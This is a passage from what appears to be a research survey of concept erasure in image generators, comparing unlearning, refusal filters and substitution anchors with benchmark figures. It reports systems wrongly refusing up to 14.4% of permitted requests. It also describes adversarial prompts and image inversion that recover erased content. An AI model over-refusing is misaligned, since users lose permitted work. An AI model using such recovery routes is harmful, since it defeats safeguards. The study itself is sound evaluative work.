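| RECE | 97.5% | −12.1% | 17.78 | −5.1% | – |
| Receler | 95.0% | −4.0% | 18.18 | −6.7% | −4.3% |
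| UCE | 93.5% | −1.8% | 18.24 | +1.2% | −4.1% |
| EAP | 93.0% | −2.9% | 17.46 | −6.7% | −8.6% |
| SAFREE | 93.0% | −12.1% | 18.19 | −7.8% | – |
| ESD | 93.0% | −9.2% | 17.96 | −10.5% | −11.1% |
| MACE | 89.5% | −36.6% | 18.82 | −16.6% | −15.9% |
| RACE | 84.5% | −22.4% | 19.10 | −14.9% | – |
| SPM | 59.0% | −2.9% | 18.04 | +0.4% | +0.9% |
| FMN | 32.0% | −6.6% | 17.71 | −3.5% | −5.4% |

Six models reached 100% unlearning accuracy, but their losses on neutral prompts ranged from 11.4% to 92.7%, so this score doesn't distinguish the least damaged of them from the most damaged. EraseDiff scored 6.5 points higher than UCE (Unified Concept Editing), a difference of 13 prompts out of 200. But on GenEval's single-object prompts, EraseDiff drew the requested object only 5.6% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original model.

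The collapsed models mostly produced recognisable images rather than noise. Scissorhands and SalUn, which changes only the weights that matter most for the forgotten data, drifted to repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls, even though each prompt started from different noise. EraseDiff placed generic figures in the centre of the image regardless of the position specified in the prompt. A single picture of a brick wall might pass for an odd interpretation of the prompt, so the collapse is obvious only across many prompts.

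The gentler methods also weakened some abilities, which an average can hide. UCE scored slightly better than the original model overall on T2I-CompBench++, but it gained 15.8% on shapes and lost 21.6% on 2D positioning. On GenEval, it drew two requested objects together 26.8% of the time, down from 35.1%. Some of the largest percentage losses matter less than they seem to. For example, the original model placed objects correctly in only 3.3% of GenEval's position prompts, so it had hardly any ability to lose.

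### Damage that FID misses

AdvUnlearn, labelled ADV in the study, trains the text encoder to resist prompts designed to bring the unlearned concept back. Its FID was 18.48, close to the original model's 17.87 and almost the same as the 18.49 of the utility version of ResAlign. But its score on neutral prompts fell by 64.5%, compared with 11.4% for ResAlign. Someone who checked only unlearning accuracy and FID would have judged the two models equally good.

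FID doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt. AdvUnlearn's pictures still look like photographs of ordinary things, but Komaei Koma and colleagues saw that they often leave out the first objects in a prompt that lists several. This is consistent with the GenEval results, where the model drew single objects as well as the original model did, but its success with two objects fell by 43.2%.

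The choice of prompts probably matters as well. The neutral prompts are as close to nudity as harmless prompts can be, while many COCO captions aren't about people. If the edit mainly damaged the model's ability to draw people, the neutral prompts would show the damage more clearly. That can't be the whole explanation, because AdvUnlearn also lost 36.6% on T2I-CompBench++, where the prompts had no particular connection with nudity.

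FID does register a complete breakdown, as it did for EraseDiff and Scissorhands. For SalUn, it rose by only about five points despite a loss of nearly three-quarters on neutral prompts.

### Whether strong erasure has to cause collapse

Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off in which strong erasure damages composition. They say the damage is neither uniform nor inevitable. The four most damaged models all have perfect accuracy, but ACE reached 99.5% with no loss on either test of composition, and FMN, with an accuracy of only 32%, lost more on neutral prompts than UCE did. The trade-off may be tighter than it appears from these figures, because accuracy here means only that ordinary prompts no longer produced nudity, and some of the more damaging methods, such as AdvUnlearn, aim at stronger protection. The safety version of ResAlign may too, since it lost far more than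 the utility version without gaining anything on this measure.

Wang and colleagues argue that the overlap between a target concept and its neighbours limits unlearning. Nudity overlaps with nearly every picture of a person, so it could be unusually hard to remove without making other pictures of people worse.

EraseDiff's FID of 73.11 should be treated with caution, because Wu and colleagues reported 17.01 for their own nudity-erased model. The two studies used different numbers of COCO images, but that can't explain a gap of 56 points, because their results for other methods roughly agree: 15.76 and 17.96 for ESD, and 25.06 and 22.97 for SalUn. More likely, the two EraseDiff models were trained with different settings, though Komaei Koma and colleagues do not report theirs. Wu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that larger steps and more rounds of forgetting raised FID. The 73.11 result shows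 that a model can collapse this badly and still score 100%, but not that EraseDiff always does.

Gradient ascent can ruin a model because it has no stopping point, but that can't explain EraseDiff's collapse, since EraseDiff, as Wu and colleagues define it, trains towards a fixed prediction. A plausible cause is weak protection of the remaining content, given what happened to Selective Amnesia without its replayed pictures.

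All of this evidence concerns one concept and one base model from 2022. A newer generator might be better able to lose one concept without harming others, or its concepts might be just as entangled. An object such as a church shares fewer features with other images than nudity does, so erasing it may do less damage.

### When a blank image is acceptable

Liu and colleagues accept a solid colour or noise for "blue oceans", where the prompt contains only the target. Most of the successful experiments with noise are of this kind. A CIFAR-10 model, for example, receives only a class label, so a request for an airplane contains nothing else for the noise to destroy. The good results therefore don't carry over to "an airplane above a harbour at dusk", where noise would erase the harbour too. A mosaic in place of "Spider-Man waiting at a bus stop" would likewise erase the bus stop.

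Nudity isn't such a case, since the rest of the scene should remain. A provider might still prefer a blank if even a rare failure would be very serious and no available method could reliably dress the person. The evaluation should still report the loss of the scene.

Li and colleagues also argue for noise on privacy grounds. They say that if the noise has the same mean and covariance as the forgotten images, it becomes statistically hard to decide whether a generated image belongs to the forgotten set. But if a model completes most photographs sensibly and returns noise for one, the noise suggests that someone asked for that photograph to be forgotten. A plausible completion would reveal less about which photographs were forgotten.

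An observer may be able to work out which concepts have been erased from a model without generating any images. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) introduces TRACER, a method that does this in seconds by picking them from a large list of candidates. It doesn't require knowledge of which unlearning method the developers used. TRACER identifies concepts, not individual photographs, so it doesn't directly refute Li and colleagues, but it makes it harder to assume that an empty output keeps the request secret.

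If a model should return a blank, using the same image every time seems better than noise. Users can learn that a plain grey rectangle means "not available", whereas noise or a brick wall looks like a malfunction. A fixed placeholder is also easier for evaluators to recognise and count separately, and developers who don't want blanks can penalise them during training.

Any placeholder should appear only when the prompt names the target. The neutral prompts in Komaei Koma and colleagues' study test this well, and EraseDiff, Scissorhands and SalUn clearly fail. Even a model that passes can spoil the rest of a scene when the prompt names the target. UCE lost almost nothing on neutral prompts, but Liu and colleagues found that its image quality was seriously damaged on prompts that named nudity or a parachute.

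## Refusal messages and blocked requests

A user who gets a blank image can't tell whether the program failed or declined. A refusal message makes this clear, but the user still gets none of the image, including harmless parts such as the bus stop in a request for Spider-Man waiting at a bus stop. A refusal is also weak evidence of forgetting, because the training or filter that produces it often leaves the model's ability to draw the concept intact. How much of that ability remains depends on where in the system the refusal occurs.

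| Where the refusal arises | What the user gets | Weights that change | What can still draw the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on the prompt | Usually a message | None in the generator | The whole generator |
| Filter on the finished image | A black image or a message | None in the generator | The whole generator, which has already drawn the target |
| Language model that decides whether to draw | A sentence of text | Those of the language model, if developers train it to refuse | The image generator, or the same network once it starts an image |
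| Words painted into the image | A picture of a sentence | Those of the generator | Possibly the same generator, under other prompts |

### Filters around the generator

Stable Diffusion comes with a safety checker, a separate classifier that examines each finished picture for nudity and similar content. Boykis (2022) triggered it while making an illustration for a blog post and got a black box. Boykis quotes the explanation that the filter "might have detected an NSFW result", meaning one not safe for work.

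The checker runs after the generator has produced a picture, so the black frame only hides a picture that already exists. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the documentation for one version of the program, lists the flagged pictures as a separate output, alongside the ordinary images and a yes-or-no flag for each.

The checker is optional. Replicate's *Safety checking* explains that the hosting company turns it on for pictures that people make on its website with two families of generators, SDXL and Flux. If researchers leave the checker on while they test an edited model, every black frame counts as successful forgetting, and the unlearning accuracy measures the checker and the edit together.

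When a safety checker flags an image by mistake, the user loses the whole image. Replicate warns that its checker can be too restrictive, and *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) used other detectors because Stable Diffusion's checker had a high false positive rate.

A filter on the prompt can block a request before the model generates an image, which saves computation, but it checks only the words. It would pass "a bowl of fruit" even if the bowl in the image contained apples. A filter on the finished image can detect those apples, whatever the prompt was.

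### A language model that decides whether to draw

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, a language model in ChatGPT compares each request with OpenAI's policies before the image generator receives it, and refuses any request that breaks them. A second model, which handles both text and images, then checks everything that enters the generator, and afterwards the finished picture. OpenAI has since published a card for version 2.6. In version 2.0, safety classifiers made the first check, according to the *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card. None of these checks changes the generator's weights.

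OpenAI tested the system on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With one of the two generators behind the product, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture and 21.9% to a block with no picture. The remaining 1.09% led to a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. Blocks were much more common for sexual content, where 89.1% of prompts led to a block, 10.4% to a safe picture and 0.52% to a forbidden picture.

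These figures usefully separate safe pictures from blocked requests. Unlearning accuracy would combine them into a score of 99.5% for sexual content, and readers couldn't tell that nine in ten requests returned nothing. The figures still don't show whether a "safe" picture contains the rest of what the prompt asked for.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an earlier generator that refuses some requests it could fulfil. The generator could imitate some artists' styles when a prompt named the artist. After artists raised concerns, OpenAI added a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist. The addendum describes no attempt to remove the ability.

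The addendum also reports how such refusals affect permitted requests. OpenAI reran thousands of conversations in which testers had tried to get around the rules. With only the filters on prompts and finished pictures, 4.5% of outputs broke the rules, and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. When the chat model could refuse as well, rule-breaking outputs fell to 2.9%, but wrong refusals rose to 14.4%. On prompts meant to resemble real use, wrong refusals stayed below 1% either way. The extra wrong refusals therefore seem to occur mainly when permitted requests resemble forbidden ones.

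### Training one network to refuse

A refusal can also be trained into the image generator itself. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Modal Aphasia* with Janus-Pro, an open-weight model in which a single language network produces both text and images. The network generates an image as a sequence of codes, much as it generates a sentence word by word, and a special marker starts the image. It can therefore begin its reply with either a refusal or a short agreement followed by this marker.

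The training had two stages, and both changed only the language network. In the first, the model learned to draw a harmless subject, a stand-in for unsafe content, when a prompt used an obscure expression for it. In the second, it learned to refuse. Aerni and colleagues used 110 prompts that asked for the subject in ordinary words or in disguised forms such as deliberate misspellings, and the correct reply to each was the same one-sentence refusal. For another 110 prompts, which asked for other harmless things, the correct reply was a sentence of agreement followed by the marker. The second stage used no pictures, so it trained only the decision whether to draw.

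The researchers then measured refusal and drawing ability separately. To measure refusal, they sent each test prompt for the subject 512 times and counted how many replies were the refusal sentence and how many contained the marker. To measure drawing ability, they supplied the marker themselves, so the model could only continue with an image. A second model then judged whether the subject was clearly visible in it.

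On average, the models refused 89% of requests that used the common name and 24% of those that used the obscure expression. They never refused a harmless prompt. When the researchers supplied the marker, the models could still draw the subject as well as before the refusal training. They scored 0.73 on GenEval, the composition test described earlier, close to the original model's 0.74.

The 24% is an average over three training runs. In two of them the model never refused the obscure expression, so in the third it must have refused about 72% of the time. Whether a refusal extends to another name for the same thing may depend partly on chance during training, and three runs are too few to estimate how often it does.

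Aerni and colleagues attribute the gap to modal aphasia, their term for a model's inability to describe in words what it can draw. In another experiment, ChatGPT-5 got about 6% of the checked details wrong when it drew well-known film posters, and 45% wrong when it described the same posters. If a network can't connect the obscure expression to the subject in words, a refusal it learned from text is unlikely to cover that expression.

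Another, simpler reason may be that the refusal training was small. Larger, more varied training might cover more names, but developers can't list every name in advance, which is an argument for also checking the finished picture.

### Why a plain diffusion model can't decline

Aerni and colleagues couldn't train this kind of refusal into Harmon, the other open model they studied, because Harmon always outputs an image. An ordinary diffusion model has the same limitation because its denoiser can only estimate noise and its decoder can only produce pixels.

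A diffusion model treats "forget Van Gogh" as part of the description of a picture, whereas a chat model can treat it as an instruction.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, used prompts that asked the model to forget everything about a target, such as Van Gogh, and then asked for a picture of it. The models kept drawing the target.

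To find out why, they first examined the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For ten targets, they measured how similar the prompt's vector was to the vector for a plain mention of the target. Adding the instruction lowered the similarity by only 0.045 on average, and a prompt that just repeated the target's name scored about the same. Deleting the target's name lowered the similarity by 0.241, while deleting the words of the instruction changed it by 0.027.

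The effect was even smaller later in the generation process. The CLIP similarity between the finished pictures and the target fell by about 0.0006. During denoising, the instruction's words received some attention, but the share that went to the target's name fell by only about 0.004. The instruction's influence was far too weak to cancel the name.

Zhang and colleagues also tried prompts that only asked for an image free of anything associated with Van Gogh or Mickey Mouse, and these failed too. The other prompts contradict themselves by asking for a picture of the thing to be forgotten, but that is probably not the only reason they failed. Naming something in a prompt seems to make it appear in the image, whatever the rest of the prompt says. The study covers a few models with CLIP-style text encoders, and a generator that processes its prompts with a large language model might do better.

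Developers could still make a plain diffusion model refuse by fine-tuning it to produce a picture of a written refusal when prompted with the target's name, just as Ni and colleagues trained a model to produce mosaics. Liu and colleagues mean this kind of refusal when they list refusals as trivial. The fine-tuning changes the generator's weights, but the written refusal is just another placeholder image, with the same weaknesses as a grey rectangle. It could also distort the CLIP score, because CLIP responds to words written in a picture. An image of the sentence "I cannot generate the apple" might match "apple" better than a picture of an empty table does.

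### Refusal as the goal when the output is text

Vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in text, so a refusal is an ordinary output for them, and some unlearning methods train it as the correct one. *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?* (Jin, Han and Kim, 2026) introduces one such method, CORE, which aims to have the model give a refusal that fits the content of each forgotten category. CORE handles requests to forget that arrive one after another. The paper uses 16 requests, twelve from a safety benchmark with topics such as weapons and violence and four from an image classification dataset.

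In such a model, a connection module P turns the features x of an image into a form that the language model can use. CORE adds small modules called refusers. Their combined output, ΔP, shifts what the language model receives:

input to the language model = P(x) + β · ΔP(x)

The number β, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the image and question resemble something the model should forget. When β is near 1, the refusers push the language model towards a refusal. When β is 0, the model works exactly as it did before unlearning.

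The trivial solution is to refuse everything. After the last of the 16 tasks, CORE gave some kind of refusal to about 94% of the forgotten questions, and SCRUB, an older method that Jin and colleagues adapted for comparison, did so for about 95%. But CORE still answered 88.0% of the retained questions, which it should have answered, while SCRUB answered only 8.8%. Many of SCRUB's refusals also didn't fit the question. Only 58% of its replies to forgotten questions were suitable refusals, compared with 91% for CORE. The factor β prevents many of the unnecessary refusals in CORE. In a separate test, removing it cut the share of retained questions that CORE answered from 92.9% to 7.7%.

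A refusal withholds less acceptable content when a model answers questions about pictures than when it generates images. A question about a picture usually asks for one thing, as "blue oceans" does, so little of the request is left if the model must not provide it. An image prompt more often describes a whole scene.

### What a refusal leaves in the system

Jin and colleagues write that CORE removes knowledge. By Bogen and colleagues' definitions, it suppresses outputs, because the original vision encoder and language model remain and setting β to 0 restores every answer. Bogen and colleagues divide suppression into changes to the model and changes to the system around it, such as filters. They argue that neither really unlearns anything and that both have more in common with alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend.

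Filters can make complete removal harder. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise him, and it probably learned to do so from pictures of him. Bogen and colleagues point out that developers could remove Spiderman from the generator entirely and still have information about him elsewhere in the system.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Bogen and colleagues think suppression would probably not be enough if a law required a company to remove particular training data. It may also matter how unusual a prompt must be to bring the content back. OpenAI, for example, lets public figures opt out of having its 4o generator depict them. A reliable block could satisfy such a request, since the request concerns only what the generator shows. A refusal tied to the person's name might not satisfy it if a description still produced a likeness.

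### Open refusal or silent substitution

An open refusal lets the user know what happened but discards the rest of the request. Silent substitution redirects the prompt to another concept, which preserves the rest but hides the intervention from the user. Liu and colleagues object to both, as described earlier, but a study of how people react to each would be more convincing.

The best argument for refusing openly is that users can then rephrase the request, use another tool or complain about a mistake. In OpenAI's test of the 4o generator, the system refused 14.4% of permitted requests. A person refused by mistake at least knows it. If the system had drawn something else without saying so, many people would have blamed their own wording. Substitution can also mislead. A teacher who asks for a landscape in Van Gogh's style and receives a generic one might show it to a class as an example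 of his work.

Substitution is better than refusal when the target is a small or accidental part of the request. If a prompt for people on a beach happens to lead the model towards nudity, an image of clothed people serves the user better than a refusal. A refusal also shows which prompts are blocked, which helps anyone looking for a wording that gets past the block. If the target is a private person, a refusal can reveal that they asked to be forgotten, as an image of noise can.

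*Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, written by OpenAI's head of model behavior when the 4o image generator came out, describes the company's move away from "blanket refusals" in sensitive areas towards preventing real-world harm. The policy covers which requests to refuse, but not what users should get when a request is refused.

A system with a language model can combine substitution with an explanation, for example by drawing the table with a cup on it and telling the user that it left out the apple. A plain diffusion model can't write that explanation, but the program around it could, at least when the prompt names the erased concept. For most targets, including styles, cartoon characters and nudity, this combination seems better than a bare refusal or a silent swap. The main exception is private people, because the explanation would reveal the same secret as a refusal.

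## Substitution of another concept

Many erasure methods make the model draw another concept, called the anchor, in place of the erased one. After such an edit, a prompt for an apple on a table might produce a pear. This can serve the user better than a grey rectangle because the image may still include the table. Substitution can also be a shortcut. The model may draw the pear in an orchard with no table, and it may still draw perfect apples when the prompt doesn't use the word "apple".

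### How redirection works

*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced one of the best-known substitution methods. An initial version maximised the training loss on pictures of the target while limiting changes to the weights, but this harmed closely related concepts. The next version instead trained the edited model to respond to prompts that name the target with the same distribution of pictures that the original model produces for the anchor, the concept chosen to replace the target. It did this by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

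For a diffusion model, this divergence leads to a simple loss. Each denoising step computes a slightly cleaner image and may add a known amount of random noise, so its possible results form a Gaussian distribution around the computed image. If two such distributions have the same spread, their divergence is the squared distance between their centres, divided by twice the variance. The centres depend on the models' noise predictions, so training can compare these directly:

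w · ‖ε(x, t) − ε₀(x, a)‖²

Here x is a noisy image, t is a prompt with the target's name, and a is a prompt with the anchor's name. ε(x, t) is the edited model's prediction, ε₀(x, a) is the frozen original model's prediction, and w is a weight that depends on the noise level.

Suppose the target is Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet memes, and the anchor is "cat". The original model generates ordinary cat pictures, and the training program adds noise to them. The original then predicts the noise given the prompt "a photo of a cat", while the edited copy predicts it given "a photo of Grumpy Cat". Training adjusts the copy until the two predictions agree, which gives it a natural stopping point that NegGrad lacks.

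A variant does without the original's predictions. *Unmasking the Veil* (2024), a later study of the method, writes its loss as

w · ‖ε − ε(x, t)‖²

where ε is the noise really added to the cat picture. This is ordinary training with deliberately wrong captions, in which "a photo of Grumpy Cat" accompanies pictures of random cats.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *SELECT*, describe a whole family of methods with one objective:

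D(edited(t), original(a)) + λ · D(edited(R), original(R))

D is any measure of difference in behaviour, and R is a list of other concepts to retain. The first term makes the edited model respond to the target's name as the original model responded to the anchor's. The second term, weighted by λ, protects the concepts in R, as in the general objective of Sarwar and colleagues.

### What the objective leaves alone

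Neither term directly requires erasing what the model has learned about the target. The first depends on the model's response to the word "apple", and the second on its response to other words. Both can reach their minimum if the model now responds to "apple" as it used to respond to "pear", while keeping everything it needs to draw an apple.

Unified Concept Editing changes only the weights W that turn word vectors into inputs for cross-attention, and leaves the rest of the denoiser unchanged. It brings W·t close to W₀·a, where W₀ is the original weights, t is the vector for "apple" and a is the vector for its substitute. If some other input makes the edited weights produce the original vector W₀·t, the denoiser should still draw an apple. Such an input may not exist for every edit, but the objective does not rule one out.

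Fine-tuning more of the network could destroy some knowledge of apples. The loss doesn't reward this, and its second term probably discourages it, because pears, cherries and fruit bowls share many features with apples.

*Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) adds a term that penalises the edited model while the new internal vector for the target's name is still too similar to the old one. A second term keeps part of the vector's similarity to the anchor (40% of the original value in the main experiments), so the target doesn't have to turn into the anchor completely. The method pushes harder against the old meaning than plain redirection does, but it still acts only on the vectors that the name produces.

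Having a replacement concept seems to limit damage to other concepts. Chatthee and colleagues erased Barack Obama, Van Gogh's style and Mickey Mouse from FLUX, then used a distance called CMMD to measure how far images of other things moved from the original model's. ESD, which has no replacement concept, left no targets detectable but had a CMMD of 1,512. Their own method left 1% of targets detectable, with a CMMD of 240. Unified Concept Editing had a similar CMMD, 268, but left 33% of targets detectable. The three methods also differ in other ways, so the replacement concept may not explain the whole gap.

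### Which concept to redirect to

The choice of anchor is partly a matter of taste. Chatthee and colleagues point out that "Barack Obama" could become "person", "African American" or "U.S. president", depending on how general the replacement should be. But the choice also affects how well the erasure works and which other concepts it damages.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on ten targets, including a cat, a knife and the Eiffel Tower, varying only the anchor. The table gives their averages, with the anchors for "cat" as examples. Suppression is the relative fall in the model's response to the target's name, and damage is the relative fall for other concepts.

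| Type of anchor | Anchors for "cat" | Suppression | Damage to neighbours | Damage to unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps with the target | kitten, house cat | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Looks similar | tiger, lynx | 10.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Broad or empty | animal, empty prompt | 12.9% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Sibling | raccoon, wolf, rabbit and others | 15.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Far away | chair, airplane | 25.3% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

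Sibling anchors belong to the same broader category as the target but can't be the same thing. They suppressed the target more than broad or empty anchors did, and damaged neighbouring concepts less. Distant anchors gave about 1.6 times the suppression of siblings and twice the damage to neighbours.

The response appears to be a CLIP similarity, which is far from zero even for a poor match, so the low suppression figures don't mean that most of the images still show cats. The measure also biases the comparison against siblings. A picture of a wolf resembles "cat" more than a picture of a chair does, so the chair scores as stronger suppression even if neither picture contains a cat.

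In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using an ImageNet classifier to count recognisable pictures. They chose 25 concepts in five groups, such as dog breeds and vehicles, and generated 500 pictures of each. They then erased one concept at a time and measured how much less often the classifier recognised the others.

With an empty prompt as the anchor, erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, removed it completely and also degraded images of the other dogs. Vehicles and buildings hardly changed, but bell cotes and oboes got worse whichever concept was erased. The original model drew these correctly only about 60% of the time, so a weak ability seems easier to disturb. Erasing one concept could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first.

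In each group, Bui and colleagues then erased the same concept with seven different anchors. A synonym did the least damage but was also the least effective at erasing the concept. Close relatives, such as a Clumber spaniel for the English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck, preserved the other concepts best in all five groups. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt. The SELECT experiment found more damage from distant anchors than from broad and empty ones, but it pooled "animal" with the empty prompt, and "animal" may have lowered their average damage.

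Using a broader category as the anchor has a weakness that neither experiment isolates. If the original model draws the target in some share of its pictures for the anchor, a perfectly edited model will still draw it in the same share when prompted for the target. Very few pictures of "a cat" show Grumpy Cat, but pictures of "fruit" often show apples. *Ablating Concepts* recommends an anchor that includes or resembles the target, which works well for one famous cat or one celebrity but is riskier for a typical member of a category.

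### Fixed and tailored anchors

Choosing a good sibling by hand is slow when there are many targets, so both studies automate the choice. Bui and colleagues search a vocabulary during training for the anchor, or mixture of anchors, that maximizes the sum of two losses. One loss is the distance between the edited model's prediction for the target and the original model's prediction for the anchor. This distance is small for synonyms, so the search avoids them. The other loss is the damage to the anchor, which is usually greatest for close relatives. They then train the model to reduce both losses for the chosen anchor.

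They tested adaptive anchors on ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, erasing five at a time. A classifier's first guess was correct for 78.0% of the original model's pictures of the classes to keep. After erasure with adaptive anchors, it was correct for 73.6%, compared with 44.2% for Ablating Concepts and 23.4% for Unified Concept Editing. All three methods removed at least 98% of the targets.

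The search optimises for preservation, though, rather than for a sensible replacement. When the target was nudity, its intermediate choices included "Model", "Drawing" and "Toy", but a user who asks for a person on a beach is unlikely to want a toy.

SELECT chooses the anchor, the concept that will replace the target, before training. A language model proposes sibling concepts, and a second model removes those strongly linked to words that people associate with the target. A third check favours siblings that read naturally in the target's place. The best candidate becomes the anchor, and the next best go on the list of concepts to retain. The method replaced cats with dogs, pigs with sheep and bananas with avocados.

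Zhang and colleagues compared these anchors with fixed ones on nine targets, using an editing method called SPEED. CLIP still recognised the target in 45.9% of pictures with an empty prompt as the anchor, 35.6% with "ground" and 0.5% with SELECT. With the two fixed anchors, it still recognised cats in 85% and 92% of pictures. SELECT also protected different neighbours, but extra protection for neighbours is unlikely to make erasure stronger, so most of the difference probably comes from the anchor. Empty anchors don't always fail this badly, as the English springer shows.

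A cleaner comparison erased 100 celebrities and used the same list of retained celebrities throughout. With SPEED, the anchor "a person" left 24.2% of pictures recognisable as the erased celebrity, and tailored anchors left 12.7%. With MACE, which also edits cross-attention, the figures were 2.5% and 1.6%, but the tailored anchors lowered recognition of the retained celebrities from 79.0% to 76.9%, and "a person" had a slightly better combined score in the paper. A broad anchor can therefore be good enough when the editing method is strong.

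For nudity, the tailored anchor was "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves", together with a gardener planting flowers in a public park. NudeNet found 647 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures. After unlearning with SPEED, it found 265 with an empty anchor, 75 with "a person wearing clothes" and 15 with the gardener. FID on ordinary captions was worse with the gardener (31.6) than with the clothed person (25.8). Zhang and colleagues write that such anchors keep the subject and context, but this one adds a garden or park, which is the wrong context if the user asked for a beach.

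### Why some targets depend more on the anchor

To see where an edit acts, Zhang and colleagues put one edited cross-attention layer at a time into the original model and measured how much the target faded. On average, the most important of the 16 layers accounted for 72% of the total effect for celebrities, 26% for objects and 24% for artistic styles. They conclude that the result is more sensitive to the anchor when the effect is spread over many layers.

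Part of this difference may come from the measurements. After erasure, the average response was 7% of its original value for celebrities and 81% for objects. Dividing the reported falls by the relative falls gives an original response of about 0.94 for celebrities and 0.29 for objects. These look like the accuracy of a face detector and a CLIP similarity, respectively, and a CLIP similarity can't fall to 7% of its value. The comparison within each category avoids this problem and shows the same tendency, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between how spread out the effect is and how much of the response remains. These modest correlations leave most of the variation unexplained.

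### Cats into dogs

*OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) explicitly aims to substitute another concept for the target. It pairs each prompt for the target with a prompt that names the replacement but is otherwise the same, such as "a small cat on a chair" with "a small dog on a chair". This improves on redirecting a bare name because the training signal includes the rest of the scene, such as the chair.

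The method also changes which noisy images the model trains on. Ablating Concepts uses a fixed collection from the original model. But as the edited model generates a picture, its half-finished images drift away from that collection, and it has never learned what to do with them. OPSD-Erase trains on half-finished images from the edited model itself:

1. The edited model starts from noise and generates a picture for the cat prompt, and the program stores every intermediate image.
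2. For each stored image, the edited model computes its next step with the cat prompt, and the frozen original computes one with the dog prompt.
3. Training reduces the squared difference between the two steps.
4. An equal number of unrelated prompts, such as "a teapot on a table", train the edited model to match the original's steps for the same prompt.

Zheng and colleagues checked this reasoning on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by measuring the gap between each edited model's steps and the intended ones. The gap grew for Ablating Concepts as the images moved away from the original model's, but stayed small for OPSD-Erase.

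A vision-language model checked whether the target still appeared in the generated images. The table shows the share of images with a cat after training to replace cats with dogs. The reworded prompts used different sentence structures, and half of those for Z-Image, a generator from late 2025, were in Chinese.

| Generator and method | Training-style prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, original | 96% | 99% |
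| Unified Concept Editing | 54% | 38% |
| Ablating Concepts | 8% | 1% |
| OPSD-Erase | 0% | 1% |
| Z-Image, original | 100% | 100% |
| ESD, adapted to Z-Image | 14% | 52% |
| OPSD-Erase | 0% | 0.5% |

On Stable Diffusion, Ablating Concepts was nearly as effective as OPSD-Erase, but it raised FID on other prompts from 27.2 to 30.4, while OPSD-Erase raised it only to 27.8.

The hardest test erased ten objects from Z-Image together, each paired with another object: banana with apple, basketball with tennis ball, candle with flashlight, cat with dog, motorcycle with bicycle, snowman with stone carving, spoon with chopstick, succulent with cactus, umbrella with sword, and wine with milk. The original model drew the requested object in 76% to 100% of pictures. After OPSD-Erase, the share was 0% for all ten, and the GenEval score for composition fell only from 61.2 to 60.1 out of 100. After the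 adapted ESD, the share was between 3% and 50%, and the GenEval score fell to 15.2. Erasing the ten objects one after another with OPSD-Erase also reduced the share to 0% for all ten, with a GenEval score of 61.6.

These are strong results for suppression and for preservation on other prompts, but they don't measure substitution. The vision-language model checked only whether the cat was there, so a dog on the chair, an empty chair and a black frame would all score 0%. The GenEval scores rule out a general collapse, but the test left out prompts that name an erased object. The evidence that dogs appear with the scene intact is a set of example pictures.

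Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen replacement can teach the model something unnatural or biased. Some of their own pairs illustrate the problem. Replacing an umbrella with a sword makes no sense if a woman is using the umbrella to shelter from the rain. Replacing a succulent with a cactus does not remove the target, because a cactus is a succulent by the botanical definition.

### When the target arrives as a picture

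Redirection depends on the target's name, but some image generators also accept pictures to edit. In *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?*, Das, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested whether three methods of changing a model still work when it is given a picture to edit: MACE, Unified Concept Editing and Moderator. Moderator identifies the weight changes that would make the model better at drawing the target and subtracts them.

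The targets were nudity, Grumpy Cat, the Star Wars robot R2-D2 and six celebrities. For each target, Das and colleagues generated 50 pictures with a different model, SDXL. A procedure called inversion turned each picture into noise from which Stable Diffusion 1.5 could rebuild it. The edited models then generated an image from that noise and an empty prompt.

The edited models rebuilt the pictures about as well as the unedited model did, and sometimes better. A celebrity detector recognised the right person in 84% to 94% of the unedited model's reconstructions, depending on the celebrity, and in 86% to 100% of the edited models'. Das and colleagues conclude that the methods don't erase concepts, because a model that had lost a concept should never produce it.

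The conclusion may well be right, but this test doesn't establish it. At each step, the sampler computes

next image = μ(x) + σ · ε

where μ(x) is the model's estimate, ε is random noise and σ is its strength. Inversion chooses each ε so that the steps lead back to the input picture. If the model's estimate is wrong, the chosen ε can make up the difference. A model that had never seen Joe Biden might therefore rebuild his portrait too, because the information is in the noise. The study has no such control, for example a person or character absent from the training data.

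Edits that redirect a celebrity's name to another concept have no name to redirect when the prompt is empty, so a company that offers image editing can't rely on them to keep the celebrity out of the results.

Das and colleagues also define fidelity as the requirement that a method replacing an unacceptable concept should preserve everything else in the user's input. They compared two ways of editing finished pictures of celebrities. SDEdit adds noise to the whole picture and denoises it with a prompt such as "random man". Their own method, AntiMirror, reshapes only features such as the nose, lips and eyes, and blends the new face into the old picture.

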